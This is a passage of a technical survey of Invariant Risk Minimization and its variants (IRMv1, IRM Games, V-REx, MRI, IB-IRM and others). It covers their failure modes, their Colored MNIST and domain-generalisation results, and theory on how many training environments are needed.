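| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.370 | 0.381 |
| Strict constraint | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

At $\lambda = 100$ the digit already determines which label the rule predicts, but colour still affects the rule's confidence enough that its test loss is higher than that of always predicting zero. The penalty needs a large weight because the gradients are small. The squared gradients of the ERM rule add up to only 0.0036 over the two environments, while switching to the digit rule raises the summed training loss by 0.31.

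### Results on Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built the image version in three steps:

1. Give each image the label 0 if its digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip the label with probability 0.25.
3. Choose the colour to match the flipped label (red for 1, green for 0), then swap the colour with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

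In training, colour therefore predicts the label correctly 80% or 90% of the time, while perfect recognition of the digit gives only 75% accuracy. In the test environment, colour predicts the label correctly only 10% of the time. The network was small, with two hidden layers. The table shows mean accuracy and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
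|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM did far worse than guessing in the test environment because it classified mainly by colour. Its training accuracy was higher than the 85% that a pure colour rule would average, which suggests that the network also memorised some of the random label flips. IRMv1 was about 17 points less accurate than ERM in training but about 50 points more accurate in the test environment.

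The greyscale network cannot use colour, so its accuracy shows what this architecture can achieve with perfect invariance. IRMv1 came within about six points of it. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often each score corresponded to a positive label in each environment. The curves were much closer together for IRMv1 than for ERM, but the IRMv1 curves separated at extreme scores. The researchers suspect that there were too few examples at those scores for the penalty to detect small differences.

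A method that matches the distribution of features separately for each label could in principle do as well as IRM on this task, because the mix of digits and the proportion of each label are the same in all three environments. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that such a method would fail if the mix of digits changed.

### How the penalty weight and schedule were chosen

The Colored MNIST result depended on carefully chosen settings. *DivIL* (2025), a paper on invariant learning that reuses these settings, reports that they came from a random search over 50 trials. The winning run had 390 units in each hidden layer, trained for 501 steps and used a penalty weight of about 91,257, which took effect only after 190 steps. According to Kamath and colleagues, the penalty weight in each trial stayed at 1 for 50 to 250 steps and then jumped to a value between 100 and 1,000,000.

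The two-bit problem suggests why the delay helps. For a digit rule $dX_1$, the penalty in each environment is $d^2(d - 0.5)^2$, which is zero at $d = 0$ and $d = 0.5$ and peaks between them at $d = 0.25$. If a network's outputs are close to zero when training begins, a heavy penalty drives them to zero. Nearly ordinary training at the start makes the outputs larger, so the penalty can then lead to the useful solution.

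An independent attempt to reproduce the experiment, described in the code repository *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, ran into this problem. When the penalty was too strong, the network returned the same value for every image and accuracy stayed at 50%. When it was too weak, the network behaved like ERM, with about 10% test accuracy. Raising the penalty's weight slowly from zero gave accuracy of over 70% in training and over 60% in the test environment, though some random seeds made training unstable. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) also reports, for other sets of artificially coloured digits, that increasing the weight gradually was crucial for IRM to converge. A simpler alternative may be to train with ERM alone first and then switch to the full objective, which *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) found effective for several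 methods.

According to Kamath and colleagues, the settings for IRMv1 were chosen to give the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, while the settings for ERM were arbitrary. This gave IRMv1 a considerable advantage. The 66.9% figure shows that training with the penalty can reach a mostly invariant solution, but not that someone without test data would have found it. The advantage probably does not explain the whole gap, because IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM when Kamath and colleagues ran both with random settings and squared loss.

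The reproduction also relied on test data. Its author found no principled stopping rule based on the training environments alone, so they stopped training once accuracy was acceptable in all three environments. They suggested reserving a separate environment for validation, which would raise the minimum number of environments from three to four.

Later work largely kept the practice of selecting on data from the test environment. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* describes this as standard for Colored MNIST and says earlier papers also used test performance to choose their search ranges. Ahuja and colleagues were stricter about the penalty weight, which they chose from four values between 10,000 and 100,000 using held-out data from the training environments. But they kept the original 190-step delay and 390-unit layers, so their settings still depended partly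 on a search that had used the test environment.

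## Where the practical penalty fails and how later versions change it

IRMv1 tests whether rescaling a predictor's output would lower its loss in any environment, whereas the exact IRM constraint tests every possible change to the classifier. Kamath and colleagues study the difference by defining a scalar version of IRM, which minimises the training loss over all predictors that pass the rescaling test exactly. IRMv1 approaches this version as its penalty weight grows. Scalar IRM does worse than ERM in one very simple problem.

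### A non-invariant rule that passes the test

The problem uses the two bits from the previous section, a digit bit $X_1$ and a colour bit $X_2$, with a label $Y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. This time the digit disagrees with the label in only 10% of cases. The colour disagrees in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The digit therefore predicts the label better than the colour does, even in training. The table gives the rule that each method selects and its squared loss.

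| Method | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Loss at 20% colour noise | Loss at 25% | Test loss at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Scalar IRM relies on colour more than ERM does. As the penalty weight in IRMv1 rises from zero, the solution moves smoothly from the ERM rule to the scalar IRM rule, so a stronger penalty makes the predictor less invariant. This affects only the confidence of the predictions, because the digit determines their sign under all three methods. All three are therefore 90% accurate in every environment.

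Léon Bottou, a co-author of the IRM paper, worked out where the bad rule comes from. Let $a = 0.8$ be the mean of $X_1Y$, and let $b = 1 - 2\beta$ be the mean of $X_2Y$ when the colour noise is $\beta$. A rule $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ passes the rescaling test in an environment if

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1 + b\,w_2.$$

Only $b$ differs between the environments, so subtracting one equation from the other leaves $2a\,w_1w_2 = w_2$. If $w_2 = 0$, the solutions are the zero rule and the invariant rule $0.8X_1$. If $w_2$ is not zero, then

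$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

Scalar IRM selects the solution with the plus sign. These extra solutions exist only if $a^2 > 1/2$, which means digit noise below about 14.6% or above 85.4%. The original Colored MNIST has 25% digit noise, so the problem does not arise there.

The bad rule passes the rescaling test because the test averages over all inputs, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The next table compares the rule's output with the label's true mean for inputs whose digit bit is $+1$.

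| Colour bit | Output of the rule | Mean label at 20% colour noise | At 25% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with digit | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0 |
| Disagrees with digit | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.976 |

In both training environments, the rule is slightly too confident when the bits agree and not confident enough when they disagree. The two errors cancel exactly when weighted by how often each case occurs and by the size of the output. The rule still fails the exact constraint, which compares the output with the mean label separately for each output value.

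### Why more environments of this kind do not help

A rule that passes in two environments passes at every level of colour noise, as in the earlier two-bit example. The bad rule therefore passes even at 90% colour noise, and adding more environments with the same digit noise cannot exclude it.

The choice between the rules then depends only on the error term. The bad rule has a loss of about $0.085 + 0.33\beta$, compared with 0.18 for the invariant rule, so scalar IRM selects the bad rule whenever the average colour noise in training is below about 29%. Above about 71%, it selects the mirror-image rule, which puts a negative weight on colour. It selects the invariant rule only between these values, where colour is weakly predictive on average. Kamath and colleagues found the same failure with the logistic loss (a form of cross-entropy) when digit noise is below about 7.7%.

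The failure was milder in neural networks. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digit images with the same noise levels, using 100 randomly chosen settings. ERM and IRMv1 had about the same test loss, and for both methods the run with the best training objective did about as well as always predicting zero. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer when the network processed digit and colour in separate branches, which is closer to the two-bit problem, and particularly in a variant where colour was the stable feature.

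### Invariant rules with unequal losses

Even enforcing the invariance constraint exactly does not guarantee a good choice of predictor. The relation between an invariant predictor's features and the label is the same in every environment, but its loss can still vary between environments. Kamath and colleagues construct an example with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that each take the values $-1$, 0 and 1. In every environment the mean of $Y$ is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$, so both rules are invariant. No invariant rule can use both inputs, because their joint relation to $Y$ changes between environments.

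The distribution of $X_1$ is fixed, but $X_2$ equals zero with probability $1/3 + 2\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments. A zero gives no information about the label, so the loss of the rule based on $X_2$ rises with $\theta$. It is $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, while the rule based on $X_1$ always has a loss of 0.47. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects $X_2$. In the worst environments, that rule's loss approaches 0.5, which is no better than always predicting zero.

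The difference is small in this example, but its cause is general. IRM chooses between invariant rules by their average training loss, which may not reflect their worst-case loss. Requiring the joint distribution of features and label to match across environments would remove the problem, but in some tasks this requirement would exclude every useful predictor, and no predictor could satisfy it if the label proportions changed between environments.

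### Finite samples

Exact invariance is also fragile when the data are limited. Kamath and colleagues took three environments with 25% digit noise and colour noise of 10%, 20% and 30%, where scalar IRM finds the invariant rule $0.5X_1$. They then changed the noise levels slightly, as random sampling would, to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% for the digit and 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2% for colour. The best multiples of $X_1$ become 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, so no nonzero multiple satisfies the invariance constraint in all three environments, and scalar IRM returns the zero rule.

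IRMv1 tolerates small violations if its penalty weight is moderate. As the weight increases, its solution on the altered environments stays close to the original one at first, then jumps to zero. The weight therefore has to be large enough to suppress colour but small enough to accommodate sampling error, and larger samples allow a larger weight. To relax the exact constraint, Kamath and colleagues suggest accepting any classifier whose loss is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best in each environment. They leave open how to implement this for neural networks.

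### An equilibrium in place of the penalty

One way to avoid the scalar restriction is to bring back a separate classifier for each environment. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, treat the environments as players in a game. Each of the $n$ environments controls one classifier $w^e$, but every prediction uses the average:

$$w^{av} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e} w^e, \qquad w^e \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\Big[\bar{w} + \sum_{q \neq e} w^q\Big] \circ \phi\right) \ \text{for every } e.$$

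The second condition defines a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibria correspond exactly to the invariant predictors if sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. If some classifier $w'$ had a lower loss than $w^{av}$ in environment $e$, that environment could replace its own classifier with $n w' - \sum_{q \neq e} w^q$. The average would then equal $w'$, so $w^{av}$ was not an equilibrium. Conversely, if $w^{av}$ is the best classifier in every environment, no player can gain by changing its own classifier.

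This result covers nonlinear classifiers, so in principle the game avoids the failure described above. It does not avoid the failure with linear classifiers, because these admit the same set of predictors as scalar classifiers, as Kamath and colleagues show.

The algorithm lets the environments take turns updating their classifiers, and it may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose two environments share a rule based on colour alone, and the best average of their two weights is 0.8 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Starting from zero, the first environment sets its weight to 1.6 and the second sets its weight to $-0.4$. They then move to 2.0 and $-0.8$, and the weights keep moving apart without end.

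Ahuja and colleagues saw similar oscillations in their networks. On one dataset, training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the average classifier relied heavily on colour, and about 75%, when it hardly did. They stopped training in the low-accuracy state, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. This rule depends on knowing that high training accuracy is a sign that the classifier relies on a spurious feature.

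Their tests used Colored MNIST and three similar datasets based on clothing images and simple shapes, with artificial colours or patches of noise as the spurious feature. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over ten runs. The best possible invariant rule would score 75%.

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | Game, fixed featurizer | Game, trained featurizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
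| Colored MNIST | 10.5 ± 0.7 | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 3.4 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 22.5 ± 0.7 | 55.3 ± 12.4 | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 1.5 |
| Colored Desprites | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 6.0 | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 50.0 ± 0.2 |
| Structured Noise Fashion MNIST | 20.1 ± 8.1 | 63.9 ± 11.0 | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 61.5 ± 0.5 |

The game was clearly more accurate than IRMv1 on one dataset and varied less between runs on all four. On Colored Desprites, neither method did much better than guessing. On the dataset with noise patches, the game with a fixed featurizer scored 51.5% in training and 62.0% in the test environment. A fully invariant rule would score about the same in both, so the network had probably learned to use the patches in reverse.

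### Comparing risks between environments

V-REx, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2021, compares the environments' losses directly. It adds the variance of the risks to the training objective:

$$\min_f \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(f) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}\big(\{R^e(f) : e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}\}\big).$$

V-REx stands for variance risk extrapolation. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) explain in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that the risk is linear in the data distribution. A weighted sum of the training risks is therefore the risk in a mixture of the training environments, and negative weights can represent environments outside the training range. In the two-bit problem, the test environment with 90% colour noise equals 14 times the environment with 25% noise minus 13 times the one with 20% noise. Krueger and colleagues first considered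 minimising the worst risk over such combinations. If the training risks are equal, every combination whose weights sum to one has the same risk, so penalising the variance of the training risks serves the same purpose, and training is more stable than when minimising the worst risk.

Requiring the risks to be exactly equal solves the failure case of scalar IRM. The best rule in the two-bit problem is then $0.8X_1$, with a test loss of 0.18. But the method fails when some environments are noisier than others. In the three-variable example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, the invariant rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has an error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The only linear rule with equal errors is $\hat{Y} = X_2$, which uses only the effect of $Y$.

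### The reciprocal principle, MRI

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the weakness of IRMv1 to the indirect way it enforces invariance. Exact IRM makes the mean label for each output value equal to a target that is the same everywhere, so the environments also agree with each other. For squared loss, the scalar version requires only

$$\mathbb{E}_e[\phi(X)\,Y] = \mathbb{E}_e[\phi(X)^2].$$

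The right-hand side can differ between environments, so all of them can meet the condition without agreeing on anything.

Huh and Baidya reverse the roles of output and label. Their method, MRI (mirror-reflected IRM), requires the mean output for each label to match across environments. The practical version, MRI-v1, reduces this to one average per environment:

$$\min_\phi \frac{1}{n}\sum_e R^e(\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_e[\phi(X)\,Y] = \mathbb{E}_{e'}[\phi(X)\,Y] \ \text{for all } e, e'.$$

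In the two-bit problem this average is $0.8w_1 + b\,w_2$, which can match across environments only if the weight on colour, $w_2$, is zero. The constraint is linear, so training a linear predictor with a convex loss cannot get stuck in a false solution. However, MRI assumes that the distributions of the label and of the stable features do not change between environments.

The three-variable example violates this assumption, because the variance of $Y$ is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other. The table shows what each method selects in the two toy problems if its constraint holds exactly. The last column gives the error when the noise variance is 15 and an intervention has set $X_2$ to 0.

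| Method | Rule in the two-bit problem | Test loss | Rule in the three-variable problem | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar IRM | $0.63X_1 + 0.33X_2$ | 0.38 | $X_1$ | 15 |
| V-REx | $0.8X_1$ | 0.18 | $X_2$ | 30 |
| MRI-v1 | $0.8X_1$ | 0.18 | 0 | 30 |

Therefore, neither replacement is a general improvement on the original penalty. The full MRI condition would not help in the three-variable problem, because every linear rule, including the ERM rule, satisfies it.

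Huh and Baidya tested MRI-v1 on two versions of Colored MNIST and on two classes each from VLCS and Terra Incognita. VLCS combines photographs from four earlier collections, and Terra Incognita contains the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues. Huh and Baidya trained IRMv1 and MRI-v1 with the augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts an extra multiplier for each constraint during training and so works with a moderate penalty weight. The table gives test accuracy and then test loss.

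| Task | ERM | IRMv1 | MRI-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 25% digit noise | 10%, 1.44 | 66%, 0.69 | 65%, 0.64 |
| Colored MNIST, 10% digit noise | 80%, 0.73 | 91%, 0.47 | 90%, 0.29 |
| VLCS, birds and people | 75%, 0.92 | 74%, 1.03 | 71%, 0.64 |
| Terra Incognita, opossums and raccoons | 39%, 1.52 | 38%, 1.30 | 36%, 1.30 |

On the coloured digits, MRI-v1 was as accurate as IRMv1 and mainly improved the loss. In the first task, IRMv1's loss was no lower than that of always answering "50%". The optimisation method also mattered a great deal, since IRMv1 with an ordinary penalty reached only 23% accuracy on that task.

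On the photographs, both methods were slightly less accurate than ERM. MRI-v1 had a lower loss, so its wrong answers were probably less confident. These results are weak evidence of how well-tuned ERM would compare, because the researchers used a small network on 64-by-64-pixel images with fixed settings. All three methods did worse than a coin flip on Terra Incognita.

### Adding an information bottleneck

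IRM has a different weakness when the stable features determine the label completely. Suppose an animal's shape is a number $s$ equal to 1 for cows and $-1$ for camels, and the background is a number $c$ equal to 0.5 or $-0.5$. The sign of $s$ and the sign of $s + c$ both give the right label in every training environment. Both rules are invariant and make no errors, so IRM provides no basis for choosing between them. But if a new environment has stronger backgrounds, with $c$ equal to 2 or $-2$, the rule based on $s + c$ can fail.

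An information bottleneck breaks such ties by favouring features that carry less information. Here $s$ takes two values and $s + c$ takes four. Information-bottleneck IRM (IB-IRM), another method from 2021, adds this preference to IRMv1. Its usual implementation penalises the variance of the features, which is easier to compute than their information content:

$$\min_\phi\ L_{\text{IRMv1}}(\phi) + \gamma\, \mathrm{Var}(\phi(X)),$$

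where $L_{\text{IRMv1}}$ is the IRMv1 objective.

When the featurizer has several outputs, the variance term is an average over them, and a separate classifier makes the prediction. Huh and Baidya compared IB-IRM with MRI-v1 on synthetic images made of two wave patterns, where the coarse pattern was the stable feature and the fine pattern was spurious. IB-IRM did much worse across 50 random choices of settings. However, the stable feature does not fully determine the label in these images, so the comparison does not test the case in which a bottleneck should help most.

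Compression may also remove information that a new environment requires. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, argue that a featurizer $g$ must preserve everything the input reveals about the stable features $g_c(X)$:

$$I(g(X);\, g_c(X)) = I(X;\, g_c(X)),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. If every cow in the training pictures has visible horns and hooves, a strong bottleneck can keep the horns and drop the hooves without raising the training loss. The predictor then fails on a cow whose head is behind a tree.

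Vuong and colleagues suggest that specialised methods often fail to beat ERM because they promote invariance in ways that undermine conditions like this one. Their analysis assumes that the background adds no information about the label once the stable features are known. This is plausible for photographs labelled by people but false for Colored MNIST, where colour helps to predict the random label flips.

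### Total variation and a learned penalty weight

Two papers from 2025 keep the gradient penalty but change how it combines the environments. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, start from an earlier observation that the IRMv1 penalty resembles total variation, a measure of how much a function changes that is common in image restoration. Their version uses absolute gradients and a second network to set the penalty weight:

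$$\min_\phi \max_\Psi\ \mathbb{E}_w[R(w \circ \phi)] + \lambda(\Psi, \phi)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_w\left[\,|\nabla_w R(w \circ \phi)|\,\right]\big)^2.$$

The averages run over classifiers associated with the different environments. If the gradients in two environments are both 0.2, the mean of their squares (as in IRMv1) and the square of their mean size are both 0.04. If the gradients are 0 and 0.4, the mean of the squares doubles to 0.08, but the square of the mean size stays at 0.04. The new penalty is therefore less sensitive to a large violation in one environment.

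The parameters $\Psi$ belong to the second network, which is trained to maximise the penalty while the featurizer is trained to reduce the whole objective. This is meant to address the problem that a fixed weight may be too weak for some featurizers. The convergence theorem relies on steps that shrink so fast that their total length is finite, which guarantees that the parameters converge but not that they reach a good solution.

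On the tasks with known environments, the new method outperformed IRMv1. Accuracy at recognising smiles in celebrity photographs, where gender was a spurious clue, rose from 76.3% to 79.5%. Accuracy at identifying land cover from satellite data rose from 64.7% to 66.7%, and the mean squared error in predicting house prices fell from 0.46 to 0.34. Wang and colleagues compared their method with other specialised methods but not with ERM, so the results do not show whether it is better than well-tuned ordinary training.

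### Extrapolating the penalty

A large network can satisfy the IRMv1 penalty by fitting the training data. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that if the total training loss is at most $\delta$, the squared gradient in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change. A network that memorises every training example therefore has almost no penalty, whichever features it uses.

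Their solution applies the extrapolation idea behind V-REx to the penalty. The squared gradient of an average loss is not linear in the data distribution, so they square the gradient for each example first and then take the average:

$$J_e(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_e\left[\,\left|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, \ell(w \cdot \phi(X), Y)\right|^2\right].$$

They propose two ways to combine these values over $n$ environments. The first, mm-IRMv1, takes the worst combination whose weights sum to one and are each at least $\alpha_{\min}$, which may be negative. The second, v-IRMv1, adds the variance:

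$$C_{mm} = (1 - n\alpha_{\min})\max_e J_e + \alpha_{\min}\sum_e J_e, \qquad C_v = \sum_e J_e + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\{J_e\}).$$

With two environments and $\alpha_{\min} = -1$, for example, $C_{mm}$ is twice the larger value minus the smaller one.

A drawback of this change is that $J_e$ is not zero for an invariant predictor when the labels are noisy. In the two-bit version of the original Colored MNIST, $J_e$ is 0.1875 in every environment for the rule $0.5X_1$, but 0 for the zero rule. The variance term still favours rules that behave alike in every environment, but the rest of the penalty pulls all predictions towards zero.

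In synthetic regressions with two similar environments, mm-IRMv1 reduced the error on the causal coefficients from 0.80 to 0.22. The researchers then trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on four image datasets, including PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored Fashion MNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
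| ERM | 30.9 ± 0.6 | 28.4 ± 0.1 | 76.7 ± 0.6 | 57.7 ± 0.3 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 ± 0.5 | 74.3 ± 1.1 | 75.5 ± 1.4 | 58.4 ± 0.5 |
| v-IRMv1 | 68.1 ± 0.4 | 74.8 ± 0.5 | 75.9 ± 3.8 | 58.4 ± 2.1 |
| mm-IRMv1 | 66.8 ± 0.6 | 73.5 ± 0.4 | 72.7 ± 3.9 | 59.0 ± 1.1 |

Average accuracy over the four datasets rises from 48.4% for ERM to 69.3% for v-IRMv1, but almost all of this gain comes from the two artificially coloured datasets. On VLCS the differences are about one point. On PACS, ERM had the highest mean accuracy. It stayed ahead when Yoshida and Slavakis added their penalties to two other recent variants of IRM, the best of which reached 76.5%.

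## How many training environments the objective needs

Most of the failures in the previous section arise because a practical penalty only approximates the IRM constraint. Even a learner that enforced the constraint exactly could fail with too few training environments, because a spurious feature can happen to look stable in all of them. A method's environment complexity is the number of training environments it needs before theory guarantees that it finds the invariant predictor. Researchers have worked out this number for linear models, but for neural networks they have only counterexamples and partial results.

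### The original linear guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues proved the first guarantee, for data with this structure:

$$Y^e = \gamma^\top Z_1^e + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e).$$

The label depends linearly on stable hidden variables $Z_1$, plus noise $\varepsilon$ that is independent of $Z_1$ and has mean zero. The other hidden variables, $Z_2$, are spurious and may be related to $Z_1$ and the noise in any way. The learner receives only $X$, a set of $d$ inputs that a fixed matrix $S$ produces by mixing $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. Some linear function of $X$ must recover $Z_1$. The theorem does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular kinds of intervention.

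Suppose a linear featurizer has rank $r$, which means that it produces $r$ independent features. The theorem states that if its predictor is invariant across about

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

sufficiently diverse training environments, it is invariant across all environments. With ten inputs, this comes to 7 environments at $r = 5$, 13 at $r = 2$ and 19 at $r = 1$. Featurizers of higher rank need fewer environments, which is convenient because they also discard less information.

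The formula comes from counting constraints. Each environment has its own gradient of the error with respect to the predictor's $d$ coefficients. If the predictor is invariant, every gradient must lie within the $d - r$ input directions that the featurizer discards, because otherwise changing the classifier would lower the error in that environment. For any $d - r$ gradients, some featurizer discards all of their directions. Each additional environment imposes $r$ conditions, and the predictor has only $d$ coefficients to adjust, so about $d/r$ more environments eliminate every wrong predictor.

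This works only if the environments differ. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution and count as one environment. Splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable creates differences but can destroy the stable relation. The formal condition, linear general position, requires each wrong predictor's gradients to span more than $d - r$ dimensions. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, with enough environments, this condition fails only in coincidental cases, which have probability zero if the environments vary randomly.

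The number of environments given by the formula is sufficient but not always necessary. In the three-variable example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, there are two inputs and one useful feature, so the formula gives three environments, but two were enough. For ten linear features of a 784-pixel image, the formula gives about 852 environments, a discouragingly large number.

Ahuja and colleagues extended the theory to finite samples. If a linear problem has enough diverse environments and the squared-gradient penalty is capped at a small number $\epsilon$, the learned predictor lies within about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the ideal one. The number of samples required grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. ERM does not reach the ideal predictor even with unlimited data. The paper also covers labels that are polynomials of the stable variables, where the number of environments required grows as $n^p$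 for $n$ inputs and degree $p$. A quadratic relation with ten inputs would need on the order of 100 environments.

### A sharp threshold

The original theorem leaves two gaps. Nothing in the IRM objective determines the rank of the featurizer, and the theorem does not describe what happens when there are too few environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, pointed out both gaps and analysed a classification model that has an exact answer:

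$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e).$$

The label $y$ is $+1$ with some fixed probability and $-1$ otherwise. The stable features $z_c$ and the spurious features $z_e$ are Gaussian, and their means change sign with the label. For a given label, the stable features have the same mean and variance in every environment, while the spurious features have a mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ that depend on the environment. The learner receives $x$, which combines all the features without losing information. If the task is to tell cows from camels, $z_c$ might describe the animal's shape, and $z_e$ the colour and brightness of the background.

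For Gaussian features like these, the best weights are twice the mean divided by the variance. The best weights on the stable features, $2\mu_c/\sigma_c^2$, are therefore the same in every environment, while those on the spurious features, $2\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$, change. Rosenfeld and colleagues call the predictor that uses all the stable features, with their best weights, and none of the spurious ones the "optimal invariant predictor".

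Let $E$ be the number of training environments and $d_e$ the number of spurious features. If $f$ is linear and each environment supplies unlimited data, then:

- When $E > d_e$, every linear featurizer that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features, except in coincidental cases.
- When $E \leq d_e$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, some featurizer that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training error than the optimal invariant predictor.

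The IRM solution is the optimal invariant predictor if and only if there are more training environments than spurious features. This condition no longer depends on the number of pixels. In this model, a linear classifier is the best classifier for any set of linear features, so the result applies to the exact IRM constraint and is not caused by the IRMv1 penalty.

### A spurious feature that looks stable

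A small example shows how the constraint fails. Suppose there are two spurious features with variance 1, and their means are $(2, 1)$ in one training environment and $(1, 2)$ in the other. Each feature alone is visibly unstable. But consider their combination along the diagonal,

$$\tilde{z} = \frac{z_{e,1} + z_{e,2}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

For a positive label, $\tilde{z}$ has mean $3/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.12$ and variance 1 in both training environments, and the best weight on it is 4.24 in both. Its joint distribution with the label is identical in the two environments, so comparing them cannot reveal that $\tilde{z}$ is unstable.

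We now add one stable feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and assume the two labels are equally common. The table gives the accuracy of three rules in the training environments, in a possible third environment with spurious mean $(1, 1)$, and in a test environment with spurious mean $(-2, -1)$.

| Features used | Either training environment | Mean $(1, 1)$ | Mean $(-2, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
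| Diagonal feature only | 98.3% | 92.1% | 1.7% |
| Both | 99.0% | 95.6% | 6.8% |

All three rules satisfy the IRM constraint on the two training environments, so IRM selects the one with the lowest training error, which uses both features. ERM with a linear predictor selects the same rule. In the test environment, the diagonal feature has a mean of $-2.12$ for positive labels, so this rule misclassifies about 93% of examples.

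Training on the third environment too would solve the problem. The diagonal feature has a mean of 1.41 there, so its best weight is 2.83, which violates the constraint. No other combination of the spurious features works, because with equal variances a usable combination must have the same mean in every environment, and the points $(2,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,1)$ do not lie on a line. A third environment with mean $(1.5, 1.5)$ would not help, because that point is on the line between the first two and the diagonal feature again has a mean of 2.12.

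When there are several spurious features, each environment after the first removes one direction in which a spurious combination can go undetected. If there are six spurious features, two environments leave five such directions, six leave one and seven leave none. The PACS images come in four styles, so a learner tested on one style has three training environments. By this count, those three could rule out at most two spurious directions, and the backgrounds and textures of real pictures probably vary in many more.

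Methods that impose stricter conditions have the same weakness. V-REx penalises differences in loss between environments, but in this example the losses are equal. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) describes a related limit for an objective based on how compactly features can be encoded. The same encoding can be best in every training environment even if the relation between features and label is not stable.

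### When a purely spurious rule wins

The rule that uses only the diagonal feature is more accurate in training than the rule that uses only the stable one. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever $E \leq d_e$. A feature's strength here is its mean for positive labels divided by its standard deviation. A rule based entirely on spurious features can satisfy the IRM constraint. Unless the labels are extremely unbalanced, it makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where its strength exceeds the combined strength of the stable features. In the example, the diagonal feature has strength 2.12 and the stable feature has strength 1.

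IRM's solution can therefore look invariant and yet contain no stable information. Failing to meet the threshold can do more than add a trace of spurious information to a predictor that otherwise stays close to the invariant one.

Simulations suggest that strong spurious combinations are common when there are many spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues drew the spurious means at random and calculated the strongest combination that satisfied the constraint. With unit variances, $d_e$ spurious features and $E$ environments, its strength stayed close to $\sqrt{d_e - E}$. The combined strength of $d_c$ stable features with random means of typical size 1 is about $\sqrt{d_c}$, so the spurious combination is stronger until there are roughly $d_e - d_c$ environments. For 100 spurious and 10 stable features, that is about 90 environments.

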